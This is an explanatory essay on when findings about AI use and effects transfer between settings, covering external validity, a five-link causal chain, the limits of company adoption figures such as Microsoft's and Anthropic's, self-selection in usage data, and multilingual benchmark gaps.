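# When findings about AI transfer across countries, sectors and groups of users

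## What it means for a finding about AI to transfer

Researchers study who uses AI tools, how the tools affect people's work, health and learning, and whom they harm. Many of their findings so far come from rich countries, from tools that people use in English, and from participants who volunteered. A health ministry in Malawi or a small law firm in Portugal has to decide how far to rely on those findings. Transferring a finding means using a result from one setting (the source) as a guide to another (the target). This sometimes works well and sometimes goes badly wrong, and the income gap and distance between the two places poorly predict which will happen.

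The problem of transfer is much older than AI. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science have built a vocabulary for it, but they use it less than one might expect. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) coded more than 1,000 randomly chosen articles from 12 social science journals. About 65 percent mentioned the question of whether the results would hold elsewhere, but only a handful discussed it separately.

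### Treatment effects and randomized trials

A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with the AI tool and the same outcome without it. If a nurse writes a referral letter in eleven minutes with an AI assistant, the effect for her is eleven minutes minus the time she would have needed without it. Nobody can observe that second time, because she wrote the letter only once. Statisticians write Y¹ for the outcome with the tool and Y⁰ for the outcome without it, so the effect on one person is Y¹ − Y⁰. Only one of the two can be observed for any person, so researchers instead estimate the average of Y¹ − Y⁰ over a group.

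Comparing nurses who chose to use the assistant with nurses who did not will usually mislead, because those who chose it may already have been faster writers. A randomized trial avoids this problem. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) explains that random assignment gives two groups that are alike on average except that one has the tool, so any difference in their results beyond chance comes from the tool. Researchers can randomize who gets access, who gets it early, or who receives training and encouragement to use a tool that everyone already has.

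The measured effect of an AI tool depends heavily on the comparator, which is whatever people use when they do not have the tool. This is rarely nothing. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which drew on 30 specialists in computing, economics and development, lists a simpler chatbot, a human teacher and a paper process among the possibilities. An AI system that reads X-rays might show a large benefit compared with a clinic that has no radiologist, and almost none compared with a clinic that has two. People in the group without the tool may also use a chatbot on their own phones, which shrinks the measured effect even though the tool is as good as before. The playbook suggests assigning whole schools or villages together to limit this.

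### Internal and external validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the tool caused the difference among the people studied. Well-run randomized trials have strong internal validity. External validity is how far the finding holds for other people, tools, outcomes or places, and randomization does very little to ensure it.

Random assignment and random sampling are easily confused. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for physicians, explains that random assignment makes the comparison fair, while random sampling allows a study to describe a population. Clinical trials almost never use random sampling, because they enrol whoever turns up and meets the entry rules. Much the same is true of trials of AI tools, which recruit staff at a firm that agreed to take part, or students who answered an advertisement. According to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whose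 account *Randomised trials in context* summarises, a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in the trial, but the claim that it will help people in the target population needs its own evidence.

Generalizing extends a study's finding to the population the sample came from, while transporting extends it to a different population. If 200 volunteers from a Danish bank's call centre try an AI assistant, we generalize when we draw conclusions about all the bank's call-centre staff, and transport when we draw conclusions about a call centre in Manila. Findley and colleagues consider transporting generally harder, and most of the interesting uses of AI research involve it.

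An unrepresentative sample does not by itself make a finding wrong for other people. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) sets out three conditions that must all hold for a result to be biased when the study and the target differ only in their people. Some kinds of people must be more likely than others to end up in the study, the effect must differ between people, and these two facts must be related. If an AI tool saves everyone ten minutes, a study of young men in one city will give the right answer for grandmothers in another. The answer will be wrong only if an effect modifier, a feature of people or places that makes the treatment effect larger or smaller, is more common or less common in the study than in the target. A useful objection to a study's sample therefore identifies such a modifier. When there is one, the review reports, an unrepresentative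 randomized trial can end up further from the true effect in the target than a study without randomization.

Findley and colleagues object to the habit of excusing studies of rich countries, such as the United States or France, from the questions about transfer that reviewers routinely ask about studies of Malawi or Myanmar. They reasonably add that a study whose results hold in only two other countries is still useful, as long as its authors know which two.

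### Four ways in which the target can differ

External validity can fail along four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Degtiar and Rose use nearly the same list, and Findley and colleagues trace a version of it to work by Cronbach and Shapiro in 1982.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject, some with conventional materials and some with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Access to the model raised performance on average, but the gains went largely to participants who were good at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers. Those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit. This makes the result harder to transfer to other groups of people,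 because most countries measure education but hardly anyone measures skill at working with a chatbot.

*Treatments.* The treatment is the AI tool together with the way people receive it. Two places that use a product of the same name have different treatments if one gets the newest model in English on a laptop and the other gets an older model in Wolof over a weak phone connection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Products also change during a trial, so the Center for Global Development advises evaluators to freeze one version, or at least record which version each participant had.

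A finding about one outcome may not transfer to another, even in the same school. Pupils who practise with an AI tutor, for example, may finish more exercises but do no better in an exam they sit alone. An effect seen after one week may also be gone after a year.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools studies of computer programmers in laboratory experiments, companies and open-source projects, where volunteers write software in public. The type of setting accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in results between studies, and the gains were much smaller in the realistic settings than in the laboratory. The pool of studies was small, so the percentage is rough.

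The line between differences in people and differences in context is blurry, but in practice it depends on whether the feature varied within the study. If a trial included both new and experienced nurses, researchers can compare the two groups, and someone with a more experienced workforce can use the comparison. If every clinic in the trial had reliable electricity, the trial's data cannot show what happens during power cuts. Applying the result to clinics that have power cuts requires knowledge from outside the trial, and a larger trial in the same clinics would not provide it.

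Findley and colleagues think the usual list is too short and add mechanisms and time. The case for adding time is strong for AI, because both the tool and the alternatives it is compared with change. A writing assistant that improved people's work in 2023, compared with writing unaided, may have no measurable effect on someone who now has three free assistants on her phone.

### The causal chain

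The four dimensions sort the differences between two places, but they do not explain why a difference would matter. For that it helps to follow the effect from the tool to the result, through five links that together make up the causal chain:

1. People can reach the tool.
2. They use it.
3. Its answers are good.
4. They act on the answers.
5. The action pays off.

Suppose a service identifies maize pests from photographs of damaged leaves and recommends a remedy. In the district where researchers tried it, growers with the service harvested 90 kilograms more per plot than growers without it. A second district now wants the same result. Few growers there may own a phone with a camera. Those who do may not send photographs because a government adviser already visits every week. If they do send them, the model may name the wrong pest because it was trained on other varieties of maize. Even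 if it names the right one, the nearest shop may have no pesticide in stock, or the insects may be resistant to it. Any one of these problems is enough to eliminate the extra harvest, even if everything else works.

Modest losses at each link compound. If four in five of the growers who reach each link get through it, only about a third get through all five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The overall effect can also be negative, since a grower who acts on a wrong answer may lose part of a crop he would otherwise have saved.

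The chain also applies to disappointing results, though people tend to be much less careful about transferring these than successes. A trial that found no effect because half the participants could not log in is weak evidence against the tool in a place where everyone can log in.

Evaluators of AI tools in poorer countries already work in similar steps. The Center for Global Development's playbook has four levels: whether the system performs as intended, whether people take it up and keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether their lives improve. IDinsight's *Bringing Implementation Science to AI*, a commentary on that framework, places access to the tool and understanding of it at the second level. Counting access as a separate link, as the five-link chain does, helps in judging transfer because access is often where two countries differ most. In *External Validity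 and Policy Adaptation*, Williams (2018) proposed the general exercise, which he called "mechanism mapping." It involves writing down how a policy should produce its result, comparing each assumption with the local facts, and adapting the policy where they don't match. He also describes the trade-off behind it: strong evidence often comes from somewhere else, while policymakers know their local context best.

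### Writing a claim that someone could test

"AI tutors improve learning" is too vague to transfer or fail to transfer, because nobody could tell what would count against it. A usable claim gives the people, the tool, the comparator, the outcome, the place and the date. An example is that, among 13-year-olds in state schools in Accra in 2026, two supervised hours a week with a particular version of an English-language tutor for one term raises mathematics exam scores more than two hours a week of ordinary homework club does. The pupils sit the exam without the tutor. A head teacher in Kumasi or Leeds can go through this claim phrase by phrase and mark what would be different in her school.

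Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write causal claims in the form "A causes B in conditions C" and identify four ways they can be wrong. Something other than A may have been the cause, the relationship may not be causal, the effect may be on something other than B, or the conditions may be wrong. They illustrate this with an invented trial in Riverside County, California, where a court sends postcards to people with a jury summons. Half of the cards are ordinary reminders and half threaten fines or prison. The threats raise attendance by 10 percent. The researchers repeat the trial in richer, neighboring Orange County, find no effect, and conclude that affluence makes the threat less effective.

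They may be right about affluence, but the first trial did not even establish that the threat caused the effect. The threatening card was also longer and more complicated than the reminder, and the clerk may have counted people whom the court excused as people who came. Trials of AI tools have the same weakness. For example, a school gets a tutoring program along with new tablets, a quiet room and an adult who watches, and researchers attribute the combined effect to "AI". If the quiet room caused the gains, a school that buys only the software will get no benefit and will wrongly conclude that the finding did not transfer to its pupils.

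### Same sign, same size, same mechanism

Claims about transfer vary in strength. A claim may be that the effect in the target will have the same sign (the tool helps there too), that it will have the same size (the tool saves 14 percent of working time there too), or that it will arise through the same mechanism (people there respond to the tool for the same reason).

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, show that if a mechanism has the same effect in two settings, the sign of the effect must also be the same, but effects with the same sign can differ in size. A regulator who wants to know whether a tool does harm may need to know only the sign, but a hospital deciding whether a licence is worth its price needs the size, and far more about the two settings has to match for the size to transfer.

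Checking either claim by comparing several studies is difficult because their results can differ for two reasons apart from chance, which Slough and Tyson distinguish. The effect may really differ between the settings, or the researchers may have measured different things or compared the tool with different alternatives. Two studies' results bear on external validity only when the studies share both comparator and measurement. Suppose a trial in one country times programmers using a coding assistant against colleagues with a search engine, while a trial in another country counts finished tasks against colleagues with an older assistant. A gap between the results may come from the trials' designs rather than from differences between the countries. Adding more trials averages out chance errors, but the differences in design become a bigger problem as the number of studies grows.

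A finding can also transfer in the sense that the same mechanism operates in both places, but the effect may then differ in size and even in direction. In a public health trial in Kenya, pupils were given a ten-minute video and statistics showing that older men were more likely to have HIV, and pregnancies among teenage girls by older men fell by more than 60 percent over the following year. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* describes what happened when Rwanda's government asked whether to copy the programme. Staff of J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that specialises in trials of anti-poverty programmes, worked with Rwanda's health authorities and spent two weeks asking pupils what they already believed. Most girls knew that older men carried the higher risk, but many pupils overestimated how common HIV was: 42 percent thought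 that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it, when the true rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 percent, compared with 28 percent in the Kenyan district. Girls in both countries might well adjust their behaviour to what they learn about risk, but girls in Rwanda could have learned from accurate information that sex was safer than they feared, and unprotected sex might have risen. J-PAL advised against the programme, while acknowledging that it might still have worked.

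A claim about mechanism is only as good as the local facts that go with it, but these facts are often quick to gather. Two weeks of questions were enough to establish them, whereas a new trial would have taken a year or more. The same mechanism can also work in places that look nothing alike. Researchers designing a tutoring programme for teenage boys in Chicago who had fallen years behind drew on trials in Kenya and India, where children far behind the curriculum had caught up once someone taught them at their own level. The programme produced large gains in mathematics.

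### What each kind of evidence can show

Very few studies follow an AI tool through all five links, and most kinds of evidence cover one or two.

A randomized trial that measures a final outcome captures the whole chain of effects at once, but only for its own participants and its own version of the tool. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, contrasts laboratory experiments, which isolate a mechanism under tight control, with field experiments, which show how people behave in their actual jobs. Field results are therefore a safer guide to other workplaces.

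Usage records are logs of conversations or visits that AI companies hold and summarise by country or task. They are good evidence of what users do with a tool, and they cover very large numbers of people. However, they leave out people who never use the tool and do not show how users would have managed without it.

Surveys can identify people who don't use AI, if the sample is good. But they rely on what people remember, admit to and recognise as AI, and people don't always recognise it when it is built into a search engine or phone keyboard.

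An exposure index scores how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do or speed up. It is popular because researchers can calculate it for a country that has no data on AI use. An occupation can score high even if nobody in it has used AI.

Researchers use language benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, to compare a model's performance in, say, Swahili and English. These benchmarks provide evidence about the third link, the quality of the answers. A good score doesn't show whether farmers or patients would phrase their questions the way the test does, or whether they would act on the answers.

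Employment records, such as payrolls and tax files, cover the last step in the chain, changes in real jobs and wages. They can be very large and fairly accurate. But it is hard to attribute changes in them to AI, because interest rates, trade and unrelated layoffs affect the same numbers at the same time. The records also leave out people who work off the books, who are most of the workforce in many poorer countries.

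## Checking whom the adoption data describe

The first two links in the causal chain are whether people can reach an AI tool and whether they use it. Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI users, so the worldwide figures on both links come mostly from technology companies, which count what they can see through their own devices and products. Each company sees a different part of the population. A ministry that reads one of these figures as describing the whole country may instead be learning about laptop owners, programmers, or students with good English.

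### Microsoft's estimate from device records

The broadest comparison between countries is Microsoft's estimate of AI diffusion, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. According to *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), the company starts from telemetry, the activity records its software sends back from people's devices, and adjusts it for the market shares of operating systems and devices, internet access and population. The estimates for the first quarter of 2026 were 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reports second-quarter figures of 28.8 percent for the Global North, 16.2 percent for the Global South and 18.8 percent for the world.

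A simplified example shows how such an estimate can go wrong. Suppose Microsoft records 300,000 AI users in a country with 10 million working-age people, and its software runs on a fifth of the devices there. Scaling up gives 1.5 million users, or 15 percent of the working-age population. If the software runs on only 15 percent of the devices, the answer is 2 million users, or 20 percent of that population. The scaling also assumes that people whose devices are missing from Microsoft's data use AI about as much as people whose devices are included. That is a strong assumption in a country where most people go online only through a cheap Android phone and the few Windows laptops belong to offices and universities. Unless Microsoft corrects for this, its estimate for such a country will probably be too high.

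Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates, warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the figures for those places are less certain.

In its report on 2025, Microsoft (2026) wrote that the gap between North and South was widening and that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. That is true in percentage points, since the North gained 1.8 points between the two halves of the year and the South gained 1.0. But the South started from a lower level, and relative to their starting levels both grew by about 8 percent.

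| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period, and it shows how many more people in the North are getting whatever benefit AI brings. The ratio has hardly moved, which suggests that so far the South is following the same path a little later. The table's periods are slightly mismatched, because the 2025 figures cover six months each and the 2026 figures cover three. A person who tries a chatbot once is more likely to be counted in a longer period.

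The averages for the North and the South are a poor guide to any one country. The North, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and New Zealand, and the South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America. Microsoft (2026) put adoption in the first quarter of 2026 at 48.6 percent in Norway and 31.3 percent in the United States, a larger gap than the one between the North and South averages. Figures also go out of date quickly. South Korea reached 40.6 percent in the second quarter, Nam reports, 15 percentage points more than a year earlier, so the "AI users" in a Korean study from 2025 were a much smaller group than they would be today.

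### Anthropic's index of one company's users

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a different measure. Anthropic (2026) defines its usage index as follows:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

A country with 2 percent of Claude use and 1 percent of the people scores 2 on the index. Denmark scores 2.1, so Danes use Claude about twice as much as their numbers would predict. The index is relative, so if every country doubled its use, no score would change. It also measures how much Claude is used, not how many people use it, so a small country with one busy software company can score higher than a neighbour where far more people ask Claude an occasional question.

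Claude's users are also an unusual group. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer website and app in November 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its users in 2026, about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which account for 4 percent of employment in the United States.

Anthropic reports that GDP per capita, a country's economic output per person, explains most of the differences in use between countries. It fitted one line to all countries and found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per capita has about 0.7 percent higher use. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a critique published the same month, reanalysed the data and disagreed. It split the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. It also dropped the Seychelles,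 whose score was many times that of its peers, plausibly because people elsewhere were connecting through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Among the 37 remaining middle-income countries, income explained only about 17 percent of the variation in use, and the slope fell from 0.71 to 0.44.

I would not make much of the 17 percent.

Income can explain less of the variation in use when a group's incomes span a narrower range, so splitting the countries would lower the share explained even if the single line were right. The change in slope matters more. With a slope of 0.71, a country twice as rich as another has about 64 percent more use, and with a slope of 0.44 it has about 36 percent more. However, 37 countries is a small sample for estimating a slope. Income therefore seems to predict the difference in use between Malawi and Denmark fairly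 well, but the difference between two middle-income countries poorly.

The critic's other objection is harder to answer. ChatGPT leads the market outside China and Claude has a small share of it, so a country's low score may only mean that people there prefer ChatGPT or a local product. If that preference varies with income, some of the link between income and Claude use reflects which product people choose rather than how much they use AI.

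Inside the United States, income predicts AI use less clearly than it does between countries. The share of tech workers in a state accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states. To estimate use across the states of Brazil or India, a researcher would have to decide which pattern applies, and neither the worldwide nor the American data can settle that.

### Household and firm surveys

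Household surveys are a good check on company records because they sample from a list of addresses or phone numbers instead of a list of customers. They may still miss people without a fixed address or a phone, and their results depend on the question. "Have you ever used AI?" and "Did you use AI for work last week?" get very different answers, and surveys in two countries seldom use the same question.

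Firm surveys usually count firms, not workers. Suppose a town has 99 firms of five people each and one firm of 505, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, but that firm employs just over half of the workers. Both numbers are correct, and a newspaper could call either one "the adoption rate". Countries differ a lot in how many people work in tiny firms, so comparing two countries by firms can easily rank them in the opposite order from comparing them by workers. Surveys that draw their firms from an official register also miss unregistered businesses.

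A survey of an AI company's own customers lacks the advantages of a household survey, even if the company picks the customers at random. In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey of this kind and linked the answers to usage records. It kept about 9,700 respondents, excluding people with fewer than five sessions, and says the sample does not represent the general population. The answers are reasonable evidence of what regular Claude users expect from AI, but poor evidence of what workers in general expect.

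### What people in different countries use chatbots for

Counting users doesn't show what they do with the tool. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), the most detailed comparison across countries, covers conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, between April and September 2024. It randomly samples up to 250 users from each country and up to 20 conversations from each user. It excludes users with fewer than five conversations, to focus on people who came back to the tool, and countries with fewer than 50 users. The final sample has 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations from 227 countries, a count that must include territories.

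Nearly every country supplied close to the full 250 users, so a small island counts as much as India in the totals. This suits comparisons between countries, but the totals do not represent the world's users, as the two researchers acknowledge.

A language model sorted each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 756 conversations. The model agreed with one of them 74 percent of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 70 percent of the time. So some conversations are hard to categorize, but the model does it about as well as a person.

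Daepp and Slaughter then compared each country's mix of uses with its GDP per capita, using a rank correlation. This runs from 1, when two lists put the countries in the same order, to −1, when the orders are reversed. The share of users who mainly did schoolwork tended to be larger in poorer countries (−0.64), and the share who mainly used the chatbot for leisure tended to be larger in richer ones (0.69). Paid work also took a larger share in poorer countries, though the link was weaker (−0.38). In two-thirds of countries, schooling was the main use for most of the users in the sample. Of the people who used the chatbot for schoolwork at all, 58 percent devoted most of their conversations to it, compared with 31 percent of those who used it for leisure.

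This is the opposite of what researchers found in the early years of the internet, when disadvantaged groups spent relatively more of their time online on entertainment. Daepp and Slaughter offer three explanations:

- Students may be the first to take up AI everywhere, and poorer countries are at an earlier stage.
- People who use AI for paid work may have moved to paid products, leaving a different mix of people on the free one in rich countries.
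- People in poorer countries may really have more need of help with learning.

If the first explanation is right, the mix of users in a poorer country will come to resemble the mix in a rich one as more people join, and a finding about its users today will go out of date. If the third is right, the difference between the two countries' users will last.

Later data show the same pattern, so it is not limited to one chatbot in 2024. In Anthropic's sample from November 2025, work was the most common use overall, but the share of coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per capita, and the share of personal use was highest in rich countries. In Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, as Nam summarises them, users in the South concentrated on learning and skills, while users in the North more often shopped, looked things up and asked for feedback. But adoption in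 the South was still 16 percent in 2026, so these data cannot separate the first explanation from the third. Anthropic favours the first. A better test would follow the mix of uses within one country as adoption rises. South Korea, where adoption rose 15 points in a year, would be a good place to start.

Daepp and Slaughter also found that the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population who know English in Europe and the Americas, but generally larger in Asia, Oceania and Africa. People hardly used a language other than English unless the models of the time scored at least about 65 percent in it on a translated set of exam questions. The African languages averaged 41 percent and were almost absent from the conversations.

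The obvious explanation for African users writing in English is that they get poor answers in their own languages. Daepp and Slaughter lean towards this explanation, though their study is descriptive and cannot prove it. Schooling may also contribute, since many African secondary schools teach in English and pupils who copy out homework questions will copy them in English. Either way, the African users in this sample are disproportionately people who can write English, and findings about them may not hold for Africans who can't.

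### How self-selection distorts a comparison

All of these users chose to use AI, which matters because different kinds of people choose it in different places. The studies that Daepp and Slaughter review find that younger and better-educated people take up AI first, so users are less typical of the population where few people use AI than where many do.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Two countries, a richer one called Arden and a poorer one called Belmar, each have 1,000 working-age people, of whom 100 are students and 900 are other adults. Students who use chatbots use them only for schoolwork, and other adults who use them do so only for other things. The countries differ only in how many people have started using chatbots.

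| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Students who use a chatbot | 80 | 50 |
| Other adults who use a chatbot | 320 | 50 |
| All users | 400 | 100 |
| Schoolwork users as a share of all users | 20% | 50% |
| Schoolwork users as a share of all people | 8% | 5% |

Students in Belmar are less likely to use AI than students in Arden (50 percent against 80). Yet schoolwork dominates a company's records from Belmar, where it is two and a half times as common as in the records from Arden, because few other adults in Belmar use AI yet. A journalist who sees only these records may wrongly conclude that Belmar's young people have embraced AI for learning.

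Estimates of benefit can mislead in the same way. Suppose that 50 of the 900 other adults in each country are enthusiasts who would save four hours a week with a chatbot, while everyone else would save one. In Belmar only the enthusiasts have signed up, so the average user outside school saves four hours. In Arden all 50 enthusiasts and 270 other people have signed up, so the average is about an hour and a half. AI seems to help Belmar's workers nearly three times as much, although it would save the same kind of person the same amount of time in either country. If Belmar's government gave all 900 adults a subscription and budgeted for four hours each, they would save only about 1.2 hours on average.

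Researchers can remove some of this by comparing like with like, but only for the features they can see. Anthropic's September 2025 report on uneven adoption, for example, found that people in countries with low Claude use more often delegate whole tasks, giving an instruction and taking the result, while people in countries with high use more often go back and forth with the model. The difference remained when Anthropic held the mix of tasks constant to account for users everywhere delegating some kinds of work, such as fixing code, more readily than others.

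Controlling for tasks rules out one explanation but leaves several others. The early users in a low-use country may be confident programmers who would delegate anywhere. Writing in a second language may make a long exchange more tiring, or people in those countries may trust the model more. A firm in a low-use country can't rely on the finding to predict how its staff would work with AI, since most of them are not current users. Delegation habits also change quickly. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude conversations in which users simply handed over a task rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November.

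### What to ask of a usage figure

Five questions will catch most of these problems.

1. What is the denominator? "Half use it for schoolwork" can mean half of conversations, half of users or half of the population. In Belmar, 50 percent of users and 5 percent of people describe the same 50 students. Shares of conversations give extra weight to heavy users, and they depend on the days in the sample as well. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends, and its earlier reports each covered only seven days. A week that falls in one country's school holidays and another's exam season will produce a difference that has nothing to do with the countries.

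2. Which product do the data cover? Claude attracts programmers, and Bing Copilot in 2024 was a free chatbot that many people met through a search engine. A chatbot inside a messaging app may not appear in anyone's published figures, although for someone with a small data allowance it may be the only one that is practical. If the target's favourite product is missing, the figure can be far too low.

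3. Where is the product blocked or unavailable? Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so low use there says nothing about demand. People who get round a block with a VPN turn up in some other country's total, which is probably what happened with the Seychelles. In a large country a few thousand such users would go unnoticed, but in a small one they can multiply the score.

4. Do people share phones or accounts? Companies count devices or accounts and call them users. Where a family shares one phone, four people become one user with a strange mixture of homework, recipes and football. The count of users is then too low, and the family is also more likely to pass a threshold such as Daepp and Slaughter's five conversations than any one of its members would be. In richer countries the error tends to run the other way, because one person may appear once on a work laptop and again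 on a phone.

5. Is the access free or paid? A subscription at $20 a month is a trivial expense for an office worker in Oslo and a serious one for a teacher in Lilongwe. Data from a free product therefore miss many of the heaviest users in rich countries, who have moved to paid ones, while in poorer countries they may include nearly everyone. Paying customers in a poorer country are an even more select group than paying customers in a rich one. They also often get a stronger model with higher limits, so a comparison of free users in one country with subscribers in another compares different tools as well as different people.

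## Checking whether people elsewhere get the same tool

People of similar age, schooling and occupation still receive different treatments if they use the same chatbot in different languages, through different channels or in different versions. The third link of the causal chain, whether the tool's answers are good, therefore needs a separate check for each language, channel and version.

### Why quality depends on the language

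A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Most of that writing comes from the web, where English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* Only 5.1 percent of people are native English speakers (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*). Spanish, French, German, Russian and Mandarin each have roughly a tenth as much web text as English, which is still enough for models to work well in them. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have almost none. Researchers call these low-resource languages, referring to the amount of digital text rather than the number of speakers. Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, is low-resource despite having millions of speakers.

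A model trained on few sentences in a language has a smaller vocabulary in it and makes more grammatical mistakes. It can partly compensate by using what it learned from other languages. If it learned the dose of a malaria drug from English text, it may be able to give the dose in Swahili, provided it has seen enough Swahili to connect the two. Reading therefore tends to suffer less than writing. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, both now old models, and found that Gemini sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but that translating into African languages was notably harder than the other tasks.

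Open models, the ones anyone can download, do much worse in languages with little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test of linguistic ability where guessing would score 50 percent. The largest models in six families scored only 60 to 69 percent in the languages with the least text, while the best of them reached nearly 99 percent in the languages with the most. The extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant lowered the scores, especially in languages with less text. A developer can therefore improve an assistant for English speakers while making it slightly worse at Chichewa.

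### How multilingual benchmarks work

Researchers build most multilingual tests by translating an English one, usually MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to chemistry. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages, using machine translations of a harder successor to MMLU that experts then review. Because the questions are the same in every language, a lower score in Swahili than in English must come either from the model or from the translation.

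Machine translation can change a model's test score even when experts rate the translation highly. *HealMed* (2026) is a medical test of 1,000 questions in nine languages. Two medical experts checked and corrected every translated question, and they rated the original machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average. Yet the corrections shifted models' accuracy by an average of about 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. A gap of three or four points between two languages on a machine-translated test may therefore be due to the translation alone.

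A single mistranslated word can make an AI tool fail a task. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a set of tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out several steps with tools such as email and calendars. One task concerned calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. An agent that had solved the English task in all three attempts failed all three in each of those languages.

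Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the content of the original. Singh and colleagues, who built Global-MMLU, judged that 28 percent of MMLU questions require knowledge tied to a particular culture. A model can do well on the Yoruba version while knowing little about Nigeria.

INCLUDE, another benchmark, avoids this problem by using questions from existing local exams in 44 languages. The questions cover regional law and history, and local people wrote them in natural language. But the scores are hard to compare between languages. A model that gets 70 percent in Greek and 60 percent in Tamil may be worse at Tamil, or the Tamil exams may be harder. INCLUDE is better for judging whether a model is adequate in Tamil Nadu, while Global-MMLU is better for estimating how much an English finding might shrink there.

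Neither test covers the way many people use a chatbot, because both use typed, standard language. A market trader in Nairobi may ask a question aloud over traffic noise, starting in Swahili, naming the product in English and finishing in Sheng, the city's slang. Both tests also ask the model to choose an answer, so they cannot show whether it writes well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested writing by having models translate a text into another language and back, then measuring how much of the original survived. Leading open models scored above 88 on the study's quality scale in well-resourced languages and below 50, which the study treats as unusable, in low-resource ones. The study also found that the usual multilingual benchmarks were poor guides to which models people preferred.

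A buyer can partly check how well a tool works for local users by collecting 100 of their real questions, in their own words, and having a local expert mark the tool's answers. If the tool gets 80 right, its true accuracy is probably between 72 and 88 percent. A test this size can identify a bad product, but it is too rough to separate two good ones.

### Which language gaps have closed

For the strongest models, the gap on exam questions between English and the other languages that developers routinely test has nearly closed. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, gives each Claude model's Global-MMLU score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. In June 2026 the page still listed models from 2025, which allows a comparison over about a year. Fable and Opus are large models, and Haiku is the small, cheap one.

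| Score as % of English | Opus 4.1 (2025) | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 96.8 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 99.2 | 78.3 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 98.5 | 52.7 | 87.0 |

The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic used a different translation of MMLU for the older models and ran the newer ones at their highest effort setting, which few users choose. But the rise from 53 to 87 percent is far larger than a change of translation normally produces. These scores also weaken one of the reasons Daepp and Slaughter suggested for Africans writing to chatbots in English.

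In the table, Haiku 5.5 still scores 13 percent lower in Yoruba than in English. Yoruba is the last language listed, so the table doesn't show how Claude does in Wolof or Tigrinya.

Results in medicine look similar. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower on *HealMed*'s multiple-choice and reasoning questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six better-resourced languages. The nine open and medically specialised configurations usually lost much more, and none averaged above 60 percent in the three lower-resource languages. Across all 14, accuracy averaged 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu. Most of the open models tested were a year or more older than the proprietary ones, so these results don't show that open models are inherently bad at Zulu.

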